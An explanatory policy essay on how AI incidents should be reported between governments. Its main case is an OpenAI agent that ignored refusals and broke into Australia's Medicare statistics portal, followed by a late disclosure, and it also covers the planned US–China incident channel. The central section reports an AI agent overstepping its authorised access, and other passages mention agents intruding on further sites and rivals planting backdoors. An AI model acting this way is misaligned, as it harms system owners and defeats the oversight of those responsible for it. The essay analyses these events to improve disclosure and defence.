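Bucknall and colleagues think that verification research may be particularly suitable for rivals to share. An AI version of the information barrier might run test questions on a rival's model inside a sealed computer and report only whether the model passed. This would keep the tester's questions and the developer's weights secret. But both sides would have to trust the computer, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a participant could plant a backdoor in jointly built systems. The tester would also need proof that the developer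 had supplied the model it actually uses.

RAND is more cautious and suggests that the United States may be safer discussing risk management and incident reporting with China than cooperating on technical work. That would reveal less, but RAND also says that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The safest subjects may not attract the right experts. A former head of China's weapons laboratory, who led it in the 1990s, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. The laboratory was much more interested in collaborating on basic science. A Chinese AI company might likewise send policy staff rather than engineers to a meeting on incident reporting.

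## Incident notices to other governments: the Australian Medicare portal and the US–China channel

A country harmed by a foreign AI system needs to know what happened so that it can repair the damage. This gives it a claim to information even if it is not an ally and has no testing institute. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took nearly 12 weeks to tell the government. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has said publicly what counts as an incident.

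### From the break-in to the notice

The website was a portal where researchers look up statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The best record of the incident is the almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on them.

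OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the Medicare portal. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent broke in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Most accounts date the break-in to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in California.

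OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident when it happened. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it began reviewing billions of old test and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the incident.

| Step | Date in Australia | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has documented the incident | 12 August | 54 |
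| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | 4 |
| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI therefore knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. It said it spent this time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But Services Australia could check the server directly, and it confirmed the flaw four days after its staff saw the email, with a weekend in between.

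The agent itself seems to have done little damage. The greater danger was that the portal stayed online with the same flaw for 88 days after the break-in, and anyone else could have found it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

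### What OpenAI told Australia

OpenAI's email said that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The model had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept access. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

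The notice was useful, but OpenAI sent it to an address where members of the public report security problems, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said his colleagues had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company did have more senior contacts in the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister about a week before the email, though it isn't clear whether Altman knew about the break-in at the time.

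The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. By then officials were also worried about publicity. On 18 September, after OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents overseas, the agency's security chief said he would ask the company to publish nothing about Medicare "without mutual agreement". His request resembled originator control, which lets the supplier of information restrict its further release, except that here the recipient wanted that power. The portal had already been offline for three days, which weakened the case for silence to protect it during repairs.

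### The hearing and the review

Kwon apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, though ministers had earlier described the activity on three of them as normal use of public information. By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

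Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations at once, even with partial information. It had recently told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. If it had met that standard in August, Services Australia would have received the email about four weeks earlier.

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to send the notice. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the inquiry that notification was at their discretion. Australia belongs to Five Eyes and AUKUS, but those arrangements bind governments, and a private company held this information. By contrast, the EU's AI Act already required developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

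It is less certain whether the break-in itself was illegal. HeadTopics reports that it broke no current law, but the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had said in September that it raised questions about whether the law had been broken. The federal police told the inquiry they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review, including a new regulator and compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a set time. Another recommendation would create a "failure to prevent" crime for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027 and has not yet said how long companies will have to report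 incidents.

A company that fears prosecution has a reason to investigate its own agents less carefully, because it can't report what it hasn't found. The government expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. That should help, but only if the protection is generous enough to make searching old records worth the risk.

### Exposure as a test of eligibility

Exposure to harm is a fairer test for access than most others in use. Australia didn't have to offer anything in return or prove it could keep secrets, and the information was about its own server.

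The victim of an incident often doesn't know it has a right to information. A company that wants to join the AUKUS list can apply, but Australia could not ask OpenAI about a break-in that Australia had not detected. A right to information based on exposure is therefore of little use unless whoever holds the information has a duty to disclose it.

The test also identifies a country or an organisation, but not a person to contact there. A shared list with one technical contact and one senior official for each country would have avoided most of the trouble with the Medicare email. The list would be short, so it would be fairly easy to keep current.

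The extent of the exposure is also unclear. The Medicare portal was an old system, and its flaw may have existed nowhere else. If the agent had instead exploited a flaw in widely used software, every country using that software would have been exposed, even though only Australia had been attacked. Those countries would need the fix quickly but would not need to know which Australian files the agent had read.

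### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That channel did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, and at their Washington summit in September they added a channel for incidents.

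The White House announced the result on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | The White House | The Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
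| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese statement kept "AI". The Trump administration uses the new term to mean AI in general, so the difference may be only branding. The term could still cause confusion if a written threshold used it, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and the Medicare break-in would not be a superintelligence incident under that definition.

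Neither statement defines an incident. In a speech reported on 11 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

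Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the day after the meeting but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

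The presidents' conversation may have been the exchange due by November. It is not publicly clear whether officials also held a separate session of the Dialogue or whether the incident channel is working yet.

### What would set off a notice

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several American specialists on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent accessing websites or other internet systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

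A low threshold would let officials practise on minor cases. However, OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations about its agents, and if even a fifth of such notices went through Beijing and Washington, officials might stop reading them carefully. The two governments could send minor notices between technical staff and involve senior officials only in the rest. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

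Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its companies report serious incidents. The United States still lacks one because Trump's AI task force cannot enforce its October announcement.

### What a notice can leave out

Suppose an American company discovers that one of its agents has broken into a server holding health statistics for a Chinese province. China needs enough information to secure the server and find out what the agent did, but it doesn't need to know how the company built the agent.

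| Part of the notice | What China needs | What the sender can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | The server, the times and the network addresses the agent used | Attempts on other countries' systems |
| Way in | The flaw in China's own server | The agent's instructions and reasoning |
| Actions | Files it read, changed or created, and any access that remains | What the company was testing |
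| Cause | A statement that it was an accident and that the agent has stopped | The model's size and training methods |
| Follow-up | Someone who can answer technical questions | Results of other tests |

OpenAI's email to Services Australia shows this is practical. The passages made public describe how the agent got in and what it did, but reveal almost nothing about the model.

However, a notice always reveals something about capability. If the agent had taken only an hour to find a flaw that skilled engineers had missed for years, China would learn from the notice that an American model could do this. Kwon called the Medicare break-in "not super-sophisticated", so describing it revealed little. A company whose agent had done something more impressive would be more reluctant to explain how, even though the victim would need the explanation most in that case.

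If the flaw also existed in software used around the world, a full description would help Chinese intelligence attack other countries. Microsoft faces the same problem with its early warnings to security firms. The sender could first report the flaw to the software's maker and tell China only to disconnect the server, then send the description once a fix was available. China would lose the use of the server until then but would be safe.

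### Where rivals can cooperate

In a 2025 paper on AI safety cooperation between geopolitical rivals, Bucknall and colleagues consider the risks that cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opening to do harm. They compare research on verification mechanisms, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, and conclude that the first two may be suitable for cooperation.

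A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as a standard form for reporting incidents. Two governments can write one without discussing any particular model, and it won't make either side's models more powerful. Verification mechanisms, such as the information barrier designed for Russian warheads, keep protected details hidden, so they can help rivals who don't trust each other.

Evaluations are harder to share because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon itself contains dangerous knowledge. Shared infrastructure could let a dishonest partner plant a backdoor in technical systems that both countries rely on. The safety of Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing therefore depends on what the two countries exchange. Officials could safely agree that developers should test every model before release, but they should be much more careful about exchanging the test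 questions.

An incident channel is mostly a shared protocol, so it fits the paper's conclusion well. The form itself carries little risk, but the two governments still have to decide how much information to put on it.

### False notices

A rival could misuse the channel by sending a false warning that persuades the other country to shut down a power station or install a harmful "repair". It could also ask follow-up questions to find out how well the other country monitors its networks, or deliberately break into a system and report the break-in as an accident.

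Limiting a notice to what the affected country needs to protect itself deals with much of this. The recipient can check such a notice against its own records. Services Australia's testers confirmed the flaw themselves, and its staff checked the logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. A Chinese or American agency could do the same before shutting anything down. It should write its own fix and never install software sent with a notice. It can also acknowledge a notice without revealing what it already knew.

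Intent is much harder to check, because logs show what an agent did but not whether anyone told it to. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an AI intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warned that a country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

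A prompt and complete notice is some evidence that an intrusion was accidental, because a spy who explains how he got in loses his access. A notice that arrives only after the victim has found the intrusion is much weaker evidence, so speed matters for trust as well as for repairs. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese and China's government had found the intrusion first, OpenAI's explanation on day 83 would have been hard to believe.

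The channel also has to keep working when relations are bad. In August 2022 China suspended a hotline with the United States after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI channel could also be suspended or fall out of use, just when each side was most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Companies would then have to warn the affected organisations directly, as OpenAI did in Australia, and those warnings might go unread.
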